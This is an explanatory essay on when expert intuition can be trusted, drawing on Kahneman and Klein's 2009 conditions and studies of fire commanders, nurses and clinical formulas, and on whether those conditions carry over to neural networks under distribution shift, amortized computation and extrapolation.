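# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether the same conditions hold for AI judgment

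## When human expert intuition can be trusted: the agreement between Kahneman and Klein

Skilled intuition is fast judgment that comes from recognising patterns learned through experience. A chess master who spots a strong move at a glance relies on it, and so does a nurse who senses that an infant is falling ill before any test shows it. But experience doesn't always produce it. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can practise for decades, feel just as sure of themselves, and still predict poorly. The best-known account of why came in 2009 from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had won the Nobel prize in economics for work on how people choose under uncertainty, and Klein had spent much of his career studying how firefighters and other professionals decide under pressure. They argued that whether an expert's intuition can be trusted depends on where and how the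 expert learned. Their account now bears on artificial intelligence too, because many AI systems answer from stored experience instead of working out each problem afresh.

Kahneman and Klein wrote in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they had expected to disagree on many issues but found themselves agreeing most of the time. Klein wrote in *Conversations With Kahneman* that the active work took about six years. Kahneman had proposed the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views work together, because he disliked the "angry science" of rivals trying to disqualify each other.

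### Fire commanders and nurses

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people in the settings where they work. It grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters quickly find the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that masters have stored 50,000 to 100,000 patterns they can recognise immediately. They also ran a memory experiment, which Larrick and Feiler describe in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015). Masters who glimpsed a board recalled it more accurately than novices did when the pieces stood as they might in a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. The masters' advantage therefore came from knowing a particular range of positions rather than from better memory in general.

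Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, looked for something similar at fires. They interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 challenging or non-routine incidents. In these they identified 156 decision points, moments at which the officer could have done something else. The officers weighed options against each other at only 18 of them. At 127, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and acted as that type requires. At the other 11, they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. Officers rarely felt that they had decided anything, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

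In the resulting model, recognition-primed decision, the commander quickly recognises the situation, which brings a single plausible course of action to mind. The commander then takes more time to imagine carrying it out and check whether it would work in this building, with this fire. If it would, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it, and turns to the next most plausible option only if no easy modification works.

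A failure of recognition can also be useful. In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water did less than it should have, and the house was getting intensely hot but was very quiet. The officer didn't know what was going on but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues attributed the decision to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together in a certain way.

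At one fire in the sample, the officers had few patterns to draw on. An oil pumping station burned for about a week before the fire was contained, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants. The researchers acknowledged that some of that difference may come from the firefighters deciding in groups.

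Klein and colleagues recorded how officers made decisions, based on the officers' own recollections, but did not score whether the decisions were right. They noticed errors of judgment in some incidents. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experts decide by recognition, but much weaker evidence that recognition is accurate.

The neonatal nurses are a better case for judging accuracy, because a blood test eventually shows whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein recount how Beth Crandall and a colleague studied nurses in an intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but the researchers identified the cues behind their intuition by asking about specific incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite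 of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, which then went into a training programme for new staff.

### Clinicians, formulas and army interviews

Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, is named after the mental shortcuts it studies and the systematic errors they cause. Its attitude to experts goes back to a short 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas in predicting things like academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

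Lewis Goldberg found one reason in 1970. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula for each clinician that predicted their judgments from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained no knowledge that its clinician lacked, but it was more consistent. It gave each scale the same weight every time, while people shown the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

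Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was a 21-year-old lieutenant in the Israeli army assigned to design a new interview system for recruits. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), the army's interviewers had previously chatted with each recruit for fifteen minutes and then decided where the recruit would do well. Their predictions were badly wrong when compared with the recruits' performance some months later. Kahneman's own assessments of candidates for officer training, which drew on field tests as well as an interview, were no more accurate. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how that person would do in combat. This feeling, which he named the illusion of validity, persisted even after statistics from the officer school showed that the validity of his assessments was near zero.

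Training in statistics did not prevent errors of statistical intuition. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would include in various studies. The experts followed their intuitions instead of applying rules they certainly knew, and they chose badly.

### Recognition, and what it requires

None of this contradicts the findings about fire commanders. Some professionals have remarkable intuitions and others have terrible ones, and each research tradition had generalised from its favourite cases. Kahneman and Klein needed a rule for telling the cases apart, and they took it from a definition by Simon, the chess researcher. In Simon's account, a cue in the situation calls up what the expert has learned from earlier cases, and the answer comes with it. Intuition, Simon wrote, is "nothing more and nothing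 less than recognition." The nurse who sees that an infant is gravely ill is, in principle, doing the same thing as someone who sees that a friend looks tired or a small child who tells a dog from a cat, and neither the nurse nor the child can list the cues.

If intuition is recognition, it can only be as good as what there is to recognise. So the environment must have validity, meaning stable and informative relations between observable cues and outcomes. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relations, through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman and Klein hold that both conditions are necessary, so an intuition that turns out right when either is missing was lucky. When both are met, people with enough talent will eventually develop skill.

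An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment, although good players lose plenty of hands, because the best plays reliably raise the chance of winning and a player can learn which they are. Traders in individual stocks, however experienced, have almost no cues to learn, because if public information could predict that a share will rise, buyers would already have pushed its price up.

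The condition applies to the specific question asked, not to a subject area as a whole. Larrick and Feiler illustrate this with the same market. A financial analyst can become expert at valuing a company, because earnings, growth and competition are informative about its value. But predicting changes in the share price is close to impossible, for the reason just given. Similarly, sports experts set point spreads that match actual margins of victory well over many games, but they cannot reliably say which teams will beat the spread.

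The weakest part of the theory is how to judge the validity of an environment in advance. Kahneman and Klein give long-range political forecasting near zero validity partly because the experts in a long study by Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But if low validity is inferred from the experts' failure, it can't then explain that failure. A proper test would measure predictability separately. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), by Thomas Stewart and colleagues, came close to such a test with weather forecasters. The predictability of the task was an excellent indicator of how accurate the forecasts were, and the differences between forecasting temperature and forecasting precipitation were much greater than the differences between forecasters. The study covered only one profession and two tasks, but the result is what the validity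 condition predicts.

The amount of practice people need varies widely. A common estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler cite players who reached grandmaster level in 3,000. A child learns to tell dogs from cats with no such effort. Hours alone aren't enough, because people stop improving if their practice stops challenging them. A doctor who spends 10,000 hours on elementary cases will not become a master diagnostician.

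Feedback can be missing even when outcomes are easy to see. Forecasters who predict rain find out within a day whether it fell. Hiring managers see how the people they hired perform but never how the rejected candidates would have done, so they can't tell whether the qualities they select for make any difference. Robin Hogarth calls learning environments "kind" when their feedback is clear and prompt, and "wicked" when it misleads.

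### Which professions have it

Years before the 2009 paper, James Shanteau had sorted occupations by whether research found real skill among their experienced members. The lists, as Kahneman and Klein report them:

| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Physicians |
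| Test pilots, chess masters, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Court judges, intelligence analysts | |

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, also explained why two bodies of research had long disagreed. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static domains such as physics. Shanteau's list of helpful task features included predictability, experience and good feedback, which became the 2009 conditions. Shanteau also listed judging something that does not change, which is not among the 2009 conditions.

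Kahneman and Klein thought the pattern in the third column was the most typical. They call it fractionated expertise, meaning that professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others, with no clear boundary between them. Auditors may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

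Kahneman and Klein had reached this idea by considering different cases. Klein was thinking of experts who meet a strange case while doing their usual task, like a physician whose patient fits no familiar diagnosis. He saw the ability to notice such a case as a mark of real expertise. Kahneman was thinking of experts who use familiar knowledge for a new purpose. An intelligence analyst may know a country thoroughly and have well-founded confidence in short-term judgments about it. The analyst feels just as confident about long-term judgments, even though feedback on those has been late, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman's cases are more worrying because nothing about them looks strange to the expert.

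### Why confidence is a poor guide

According to Kahneman and Klein, a baseless intuition feels the same as a skilled one because memory supplies both in the same way, as a single answer with no sign of its source. Shane Frederick's bat-and-ball problem is the standard demonstration. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Checking takes seconds, yet about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered incorrectly, as did up to 90% at less selective universities.

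In other cases people answer an easier question than the one they heard. Told that a student named Julie read fluently at age four, most people immediately think of a university grade average about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading predicts little about grades sixteen or more years later, but the number feels right because it matches the story. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence generally depends more on the consistency of the available information than on its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can leave people very sure of themselves.

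In some professions, confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Larrick and Feiler report that when American meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, and experienced bridge players are nearly as well calibrated. Klein's experts, such as engineers and logistics specialists, tend to refuse questions outside their competence. But all of these people get clear feedback and often face direct consequences for error. Their confidence is informative because the conditions for skill hold, so an outsider can't use it to find out whether those conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring confidence and examining the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning in it.

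### When a formula does better

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies, compared with Meehl's 20, that tested clinicians against formulas in predicting human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and clinicians did better in 8. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, an advantage that was consistent but not huge. The review excluded predictions about things other than people, such as the weather. Stewart's weather forecasters did about as well as a statistical formula and better than the forecasting model then in operation.

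Kahneman and Klein reject the common reading of such results, that experts are inept. None of the studies found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. People usually find strong cues, given enough experience and quick feedback. They do badly with weak cues, which are hard to detect and help only if applied consistently. So Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to outperform people substantially in two situations. One is very low validity, where the algorithm will often be wrong but less often than the person. They cite loan approval, in which few borrowers default and the signs are faint. The other is very high validity, where people would be nearly perfect if their attention never lapsed, as with the job done by automatic trains in airports.

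An algorithm has preconditions of its own, and Kahneman and Klein list five:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable, measurable outcome to predict
- a body of similar cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete

Because of the last item, they want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment and to watch for changes in its environment. They admit that this is hard because human operators grow passive once an algorithm is in charge, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

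### What stayed in dispute

After the paper appeared, Kahneman and Klein gave a joint interview to McKinsey Quarterly that made their remaining differences clearer. Kahneman would distrust intuition about any problem that is unique or nearly so. Klein thinks major business decisions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, even though they aren't made in high-validity environments. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as a pilot's preparations for takeoff, but thinks ambiguous situations call for expertise that a checklist can't capture. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in ambiguous situations, to curb overconfidence. Kahneman would also postpone intuition until the facts are in, while Klein worries that techniques for avoiding error can get in the way of insight.

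Kahneman and Klein nearly swapped roles on whether to trust your gut. Klein said you should never do so if that means acting on it without worry, and Kahneman replied that under time pressure you have to.

Most of these disputes concern cases between the clear extremes, and the 2009 conditions don't settle them because they set no threshold for "sufficiently high" validity or "adequate" opportunity to learn. We can use the conditions to rank firefighting above stock picking, but not to decide whether a board of directors has enough experience of acquisitions to trust its intuition.

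A more basic objection is that the conditions put too much weight on the individual's own experience. Larrick and Feiler raise this objection to analyses of learning environments in general, because people also learn from what others found out. People can learn from others which mushrooms are poisonous, and medical students study treatments based on thousands of past cases before they meet a patient. A person can therefore become skilled in an environment where someone learning alone would have died or learned very little.

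Much of the reply to this objection comes from Larrick and Feiler themselves. Textbook knowledge becomes skill only when the student practises applying it and gets quick, accurate feedback, as on hospital rounds under an attending physician. Collective knowledge can also be wrong for centuries, as it was about bloodletting. And pooling experience doesn't increase validity, since even a whole profession can't find cues that don't exist. The objection does change the practice condition, though. To judge an expert, one has to ask what feedback that person has had, how the expert's teachers came by their knowledge, and whether anyone tested it.

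### The same question for a trained network

The algorithms Kahneman and Klein had in mind were mostly short formulas with a handful of variables that somebody had chosen. A trained network is instead a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, engineers run examples through it, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers to reduce the error, without anyone specifying which cues to use. After training, the numbers normally stay fixed, and each new case goes through the same arithmetic.

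A network's training distribution is the kinds of cases it learned from and how often each kind appeared. For a network that reads chest X-rays, this includes the hospitals and machines the images came from, which diseases they showed and how often. A case unlike those is out of distribution, as the pumping station fire was for the local officers.

An answer that a network produces in this way is an amortized judgment. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. The heavy computation happens once, in training, and each later answer reuses its results with little further computation. The alternative is direct computation, which means working out an answer for the case at hand. A chess program does this when it searches through moves and replies, and so does a weather model when it simulates the atmosphere step by step. A system can also combine the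 two, much as a fire commander thinks of an action by recognizing the situation and then tests it by imagining the result.

A network therefore resembles both sides in the old contest between clinicians and formulas. It is as consistent as a formula, and it can learn weak cues from more cases than any clinician will see in a lifetime. But like the nurse, it learned its cues from experience, and they may be just as hard to state. Whether it also shares the nurse's limits is an open question. If it does, the regularity of the environment, the cases covered in training and the quality of the feedback should predict when its judgment will hold or fail on unfamiliar cases.

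## Theory: how the conditions carry over to a trained network

Anyone who judges from experience has learned in one setting and decides in another. In the learning setting, L, a person finds out how things are related. In the target setting, T, the person uses that knowledge to predict or choose. Robin Hogarth, who named kind and wicked learning environments, later redefined them by comparing the information in these two settings. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call an environment kind if the information in L and T matches or differs only by chance, and wicked if it differs systematically.

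### Six ways for learning and use to match

Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test. The manager has seen how past recruits with various scores turned out and now has to judge new applicants. A spam filter is in much the same position, since a company trains it on messages that people have labelled and then runs it on new mail. The hiring cases below are theirs, but they mention machine learning only in passing, so the spam cases are an inference from their definitions.

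| Case | How L relates to T | Hiring manager | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | The training set contains every message the filter will ever sort, correctly labelled |
| B | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | New mail resembles the training mail, but some messages are ambiguous |
| C | L lacks part of T | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody knows how they would have done | The company has labels only for messages that people opened |
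| D | T lacks part of L | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Another filter now removes the obvious spam first |
| E | They overlap, with systematic differences | Recruits get excellent mentors, which inflates their performance | Users seldom check the spam folder, so mistakes there count as successes |
| F | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the job | The new mail is in a language that was absent from training |

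Cases A and B are kind and the other four are wicked. A kind environment can still be hard to predict. Hogarth and colleagues point out that with enough noise, predictions in case B can be worse than in case C. But more experience helps in case B because random errors average out. A manager who sees more recruits gets a better idea of how useful the test is, even if it turns out to be of little use. A manager in case C can see a thousand more high scorers and still know nothing about low scorers. This matters to anyone who builds networks, because the usual remedy for a weak network is more data, which may not help if the data has a gap like the one in case C.

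Case D is less serious for a machine than it looks. The filter has already handled every kind of message it will now receive, and its rule may be as good as ever, but its success rate changes with the mix of messages. Suppose nine in ten messages are easy, and the filter sorts all of those correctly and 90% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 99%. Once another filter removes the easy messages, the unchanged filter's accuracy falls to 90%.

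Case E includes self-fulfilling prophecies, such as Hogarth's best-known example. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought the tongue's appearance was highly revealing, so he felt patients' tongues before making his forecasts. His forecasts were always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

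The physician's feedback depended on his own actions, so anyone who checked only whether his forecasts came true, and whether he found out, would have mistaken him for an expert. The spam filter in case E has the same problem. When it hides a legitimate message and nobody complains, the lack of complaints goes into the next round of training as proof that the message was spam. A hospital model whose warnings change how staff treat a patient can go wrong in a similar way.

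People tend to assume that T matches L. Hogarth and colleagues give several reasons, including that the assumption is simple and that even people who know cases are missing may not know how to correct for them. The same assumption is built more strictly into a network with fixed weights, which applies what it learned from L to every input. Unless its designers have added some check, it processes an unusual case the same way as any other.

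### A bound on the error in a new setting

Computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that engineers trained on one group of users and want to use for somebody new. The old users' mail is the source domain and the new user's mail is the target domain, which correspond to L and T. They prove a limit on how often the filter can be wrong for the new user:

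target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Source error is how often the filter is wrong on the kind of mail it learned from. The divergence, d, measures how different the two streams of mail are, based on the rules that the learning method could produce. Any two of these rules disagree on some share of source mail and some share of target mail, and d is twice the largest difference between those shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any one of these rules can achieve. If source error is 2%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, the filter will be wrong on at most 15% of the new user's mail.

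The proof is short. The filter can be wrong on new mail only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often on new mail than on old mail. On old mail, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

The three terms match the 2009 conditions fairly closely, though this is an inference, because Ben-David and colleagues don't discuss human expertise. Source error is low if the cues are informative and the learner has practised enough. Divergence is low if training covered the cases that now arise. λ is low if the cues mean the same thing in training and in use, which is the "stable" part of validity. For example, if one user subscribes to a newsletter that another regards as junk, no single rule can satisfy both, however much mail the filter was trained on.

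The bound has no separate term for the quality of feedback, because it takes the labels as given. The typhoid physician had a source error of zero on his own records. His rule would have failed for a colleague with clean hands, because patients with the same tongues would have had different outcomes.

In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) splits the extra error into a part due to covariate shift, a change in which cases turn up, and a part due to posterior drift, a change in the right answer for a given case. Cases C and D fit naturally under covariate shift. Mohri's lecture slides define a problem that matches case C almost exactly, in which the right answers are the same in both domains but the source cases lie within the target's range and may not fill it. Case E often involves posterior drift as well, because the learner's actions have altered the outcomes.

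An operator can estimate divergence without any labels by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If it can't do better than chance, the old and new messages look alike to that kind of classifier. But λ depends on the right answers in the target domain, which the operator can learn only by waiting for outcomes or paying people to label cases. Unfamiliar mail is therefore much easier to detect than mail that looks familiar but now needs a different label.

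For a large network, the bound is useful only as a way of thinking about the problem. It is an upper limit on error, so a high value means that low error isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't predict failure. The full theorem also has a term for estimating d from samples, which grows with the flexibility of the learning method. If the standard measure of flexibility is a million and the engineers have a million unlabelled messages from each domain, that term alone is about 21, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

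### The lens model

A bound gives the worst case, but psychologists use the lens model to see how validity, consistency and learned knowledge combine in an ordinary judgment. Egon Brunswik developed the model from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. A forecaster can't observe tomorrow's weather, only cues such as today's temperature, and these cues act as a lens between the person and the thing judged. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* (2025) that the model is symmetrical. One side contains the relations between the cues and the outcome, and the other contains the relations between the same cues and the judgment.

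Researchers fit a weighted sum of the cues to each side, one formula for the outcomes and one for the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues as the environment does.
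- Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the outcomes follow their formula.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, or how closely the judgments follow theirs.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero if, for instance, the judge uses a valid cue that the researchers left out.

C is usually small, so this example sets it to zero. It also assumes that G is 0.9, meaning that the judge has learned the cues well. In a predictable environment, with Re at 0.9, a person whose consistency is 0.8 achieves a correlation of 0.65. A machine that applies the same weights with perfect consistency achieves 0.81. If Re is only 0.3, the person achieves 0.22 and the machine 0.27. The machine is better by the same proportion in both environments, but neither can do well in the second because Re multiplies the other terms.

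Now suppose the environment shifts so that the cues carry different weights and G falls to 0.2, while the environment remains as predictable as before, with Re at 0.9. The machine's achievement drops from 0.81 to 0.18, but its consistency remains perfect, so giving it the same case twice would not reveal the drop.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 task environments from 78 papers, covering about 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Replacing each judge with the judge's own formula would have raised average achievement to about 0.64. Lewis Goldberg found the same effect with clinicians.

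Results vary widely around the averages. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their ratings and how long the patients lived was -0.001. In another study on the list, psychology students forecasting sales reached 0.98. A low correlation doesn't show what went wrong, because the slides might contain little information about survival or the pathologists might have used that information badly. The equation separates these two explanations.

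It also raises a difficulty for Kahneman and Klein, who expected algorithms to have a large advantage where validity is very low. In the equation, perfect consistency brings the same proportional gain at every level of Re, so any extra advantage must come from people matching the cues worse, or applying them less consistently, when outcomes are noisy. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign of either. Across environments, predictability correlated -0.01 with matching and 0.08 with consistency. People did match worse when there were many cues, with G averaging 0.71 for more than three cues and 0.88 for fewer, so the number of cues may matter more than the noise. The evidence isn't decisive, because it compares averages from very different studies, and in most of them the researchers gave people the cues instead of leaving them to find faint ones.

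The equation needs one adjustment before it fits a neural network. Rs measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judgments, but a network may combine cues in more complicated ways, so its Rs can be below 1 even if it always gives the same answer to the same case. To fix this, we replace the weighted sum on the environment's side with the best possible prediction from the cues, whatever its form. The outcome then equals that prediction plus an error unrelated to anything in the cues. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same cues can be right only by tracking the prediction, so r = G·Re exactly. This result follows from algebra, not from the lens model studies. A network can therefore fail either because the cues don't contain the answer or because it has learned the wrong relation for the cases at hand.

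### Amortized and direct computation

Whether G survives a shift depends on how the network produces its answers. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the choice mathematically. Many problems amount to finding the answer y that minimises some cost f(y; x), where x describes the case. Direct computation does this for each x, usually by trying an answer and improving it step by step, while amortized computation trains a model, ŷ(x), to predict the result. In one common version, training adjusts the model's numbers to minimise

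the average, over cases x drawn from p(x), of the gap between ŷ(x) and the true solution y*(x)

where p(x) is the training distribution.

In one of Amos's examples, a network sets 17 joint torques for a simulated humanoid about 1,000 times faster than an optimiser that starts from scratch. But the average is taken only over p(x), so a type of case that makes up one training example in 10,000 has one ten-thousandth of the weight, and a type that never occurs has none. Two networks with identical training scores can give completely different answers to a type of case that never occurs in training. Amos reports that amortization works best when the range of cases is narrow and well defined, and that in practice these methods can generalise very poorly.

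For example, suppose a program has to estimate the square root of any number from 1 to 4 using a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error over that range is 0.741 + 0.326x. It is never off by more than 0.07 between 1 and 4. For x = 2, it gives 1.39, close to the true value of 1.41. For x = 100, it gives 33.3, but the true value is 10.

Squaring the answer exposes the error, since 33.3 squared is about 1,111, not 100. A direct method such as Newton's can then take over. It repeatedly replaces a guess y with the average of y and x/y. If the guess is too high, x/y is too low, so the average is closer. Starting from 33.3, the guesses run 18.17, 11.84, 10.14 and 10.00. Amos recommends the same arrangement for real systems, using a quick check where one exists to flag badly solved cases and send them to a standard solver. A wrong amortized answer is most likely to go unnoticed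 when it is hard to check, as with a forecast of how an applicant will perform in five years.

A neural network can bend to follow a curve, but outside its training range a common type behaves almost like a straight line. This type is built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under idealised assumptions, such a network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The square root was among the functions the networks failed to extend.

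More data from the same range improves the fit only within that range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks to reproduce x². When they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell about eightfold. The networks' output had hardly any more straight segments than before, but the joints between the segments were better placed. Rocha and colleagues also cite a study of 20,910 models by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, in which some types of network never generalised beyond their training range on certain tasks, however much data and training time they had.

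Networks can extrapolate when their structure suits the problem. Xu and colleagues prove that ReLU networks learn a linear relation correctly everywhere, provided the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. They also found that graph networks, which pass information along the links between points, could find shortest paths on unfamiliar graphs if the designers built in the right non-linear step. Similarly, if a network learns square roots by predicting the logarithm of the root from the logarithm of x, the target is a straight line with a slope of one half. The network's straight-line extrapolation is then correct if training includes numbers both above and below 1.

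Rocha and colleagues turn this into a general rule: a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This is hard to dispute if the model's answers must be exactly right, but it is too strict if they only need to be useful. The line above gives 2.21 for the square root of 4.5, which is actually 2.12, and many purposes would tolerate that 4% error. Approximations often get worse gradually, and it takes experiments to find out how fast. Rocha and colleagues add that in the successful designs a person supplied the structure in advance. The graph network's designers knew how shortest paths work, and anyone who suggests using logarithms already knows something about roots.

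### Whether a network can learn a procedure

Beren Millidge drew a broader conclusion in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post for the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimiser, such as a chess search program, is limited mainly by computing time. Given the rules and enough time, it can play superbly without having seen a game. An amortised system would need to see millions of games, and on a new position it can only extend what it learned from them. Its performance on cases unlike its training data therefore depends entirely on how its network, which approximates the true solution, generalises. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly can't generalise accurately to cases arbitrarily far from their training.

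Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimisers would differ even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one would find the best prediction of what its dataset would contain. For example, if someone asked a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem nobody has yet solved, a perfect model of today's internet would produce what people today would write if they tried to imagine such a book.

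A reader who replied to the post objected that computing power can also produce more training data. In a game, a program can generate as many positions as its owners can afford. This weakens Millidge's argument wherever a reliable simulator exists, because engineers can then pay to have the training data cover more situations. It doesn't help with a textbook from 2100, because no reliable simulator can generate one.

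A more serious objection is that the learned mapping may contain a general procedure. Training rewards reducing the average error, and for some problems the most efficient way to do that may be to learn a method for solving them. Another reader doubted that anyone knows enough about networks to rule out search inside them. Millidge had already conceded part of this, noting that language models can learn to do linear regression on examples they have just been given, possibly by an internal step-by-step method.

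Evidence for something like search has since appeared in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network might not have used this information, so they also tested what affected its choice of move. They found that activity on the squares of future moves was unusually important to that choice, and that parts of the network carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves.

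This disproves any claim that a network answering in one pass can only match patterns. It is less clear how far such networks can therefore be trusted on unfamiliar cases. The chess network looks two turns ahead in a domain where it trained intensively, and a learned procedure can itself depend on familiar patterns. A procedure extends the range over which a network can be trusted, but a single pass has a fixed number of steps, which limits that range. Suppose a network had learned four rounds of Newton's method, starting from the line above. It would get the square root of 100 right, far outside its training range, and would appear to have mastered square roots. But for a million it would answer about 20,400, and it would need eleven rounds to reach the correct root of 1,000.

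Developers can work around that limit by adding steps outside the network. Chess and Go programs combine learned evaluations with search, and language models can write out their reasoning, feeding each new word into the next pass. Millidge expects advanced systems to be hybrids of this kind. He sees people as hybrids too, because they act on habit in familiar situations and plan when something is new and important.

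### How a network differs from a human learner

The argument so far treats a network as an expert with a different history. But networks and human experts differ in other ways, some of which favour the network and some the human. This comparison is again mostly inference, though parts of it rest on the human studies.

The most obvious difference is that a network sees many more cases than a person does, which widens its coverage. But it usually needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing, as Millidge's chess example suggests. In a wicked environment, the extra cases repeat the same bias, so a spam filter that learns from a million unopened spam folders is as biased as one that learns from a thousand.

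Consistency helps the network within its range, as in the lens model. (Chatbots' answers do vary, mainly because their operators have them choose words partly at random.) Outside its range, consistency makes things worse, because ten hospitals using copies of one network will all get the same wrong answer about a new disease. Ten doctors, being less consistent, would make different mistakes, and their disagreement might alert somebody.

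Networks should have an advantage with weak cues, which fits the drop in human matching when there are many cues. But some of the weak relations a network learns may hold only in its training data. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Sand is an excellent cue for camels in that collection, but it fails when a camel is photographed in a zoo. A person who knows what a camel is would not rely on sand, because people bring knowledge from outside the task.

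People can also notice that something is odd and change their method, as did the officer who ordered a crew out of a burning house. A network can do the same only if training gave it a usable signal that an input is unfamiliar and its designers gave the system something else to do when that signal appears.

### What the conditions predict

If the human conditions carry over, the validity of the cues should limit how accurate a network can get. Where the cues only weakly predict the outcome, networks should beat people by a modest margin and then stop improving, however large they become. A network that kept getting more accurate with the same cues, well past the estimated limit of what they can predict, would count against this. As with human experts, that limit has to be estimated independently of the network's performance, or the argument is circular.

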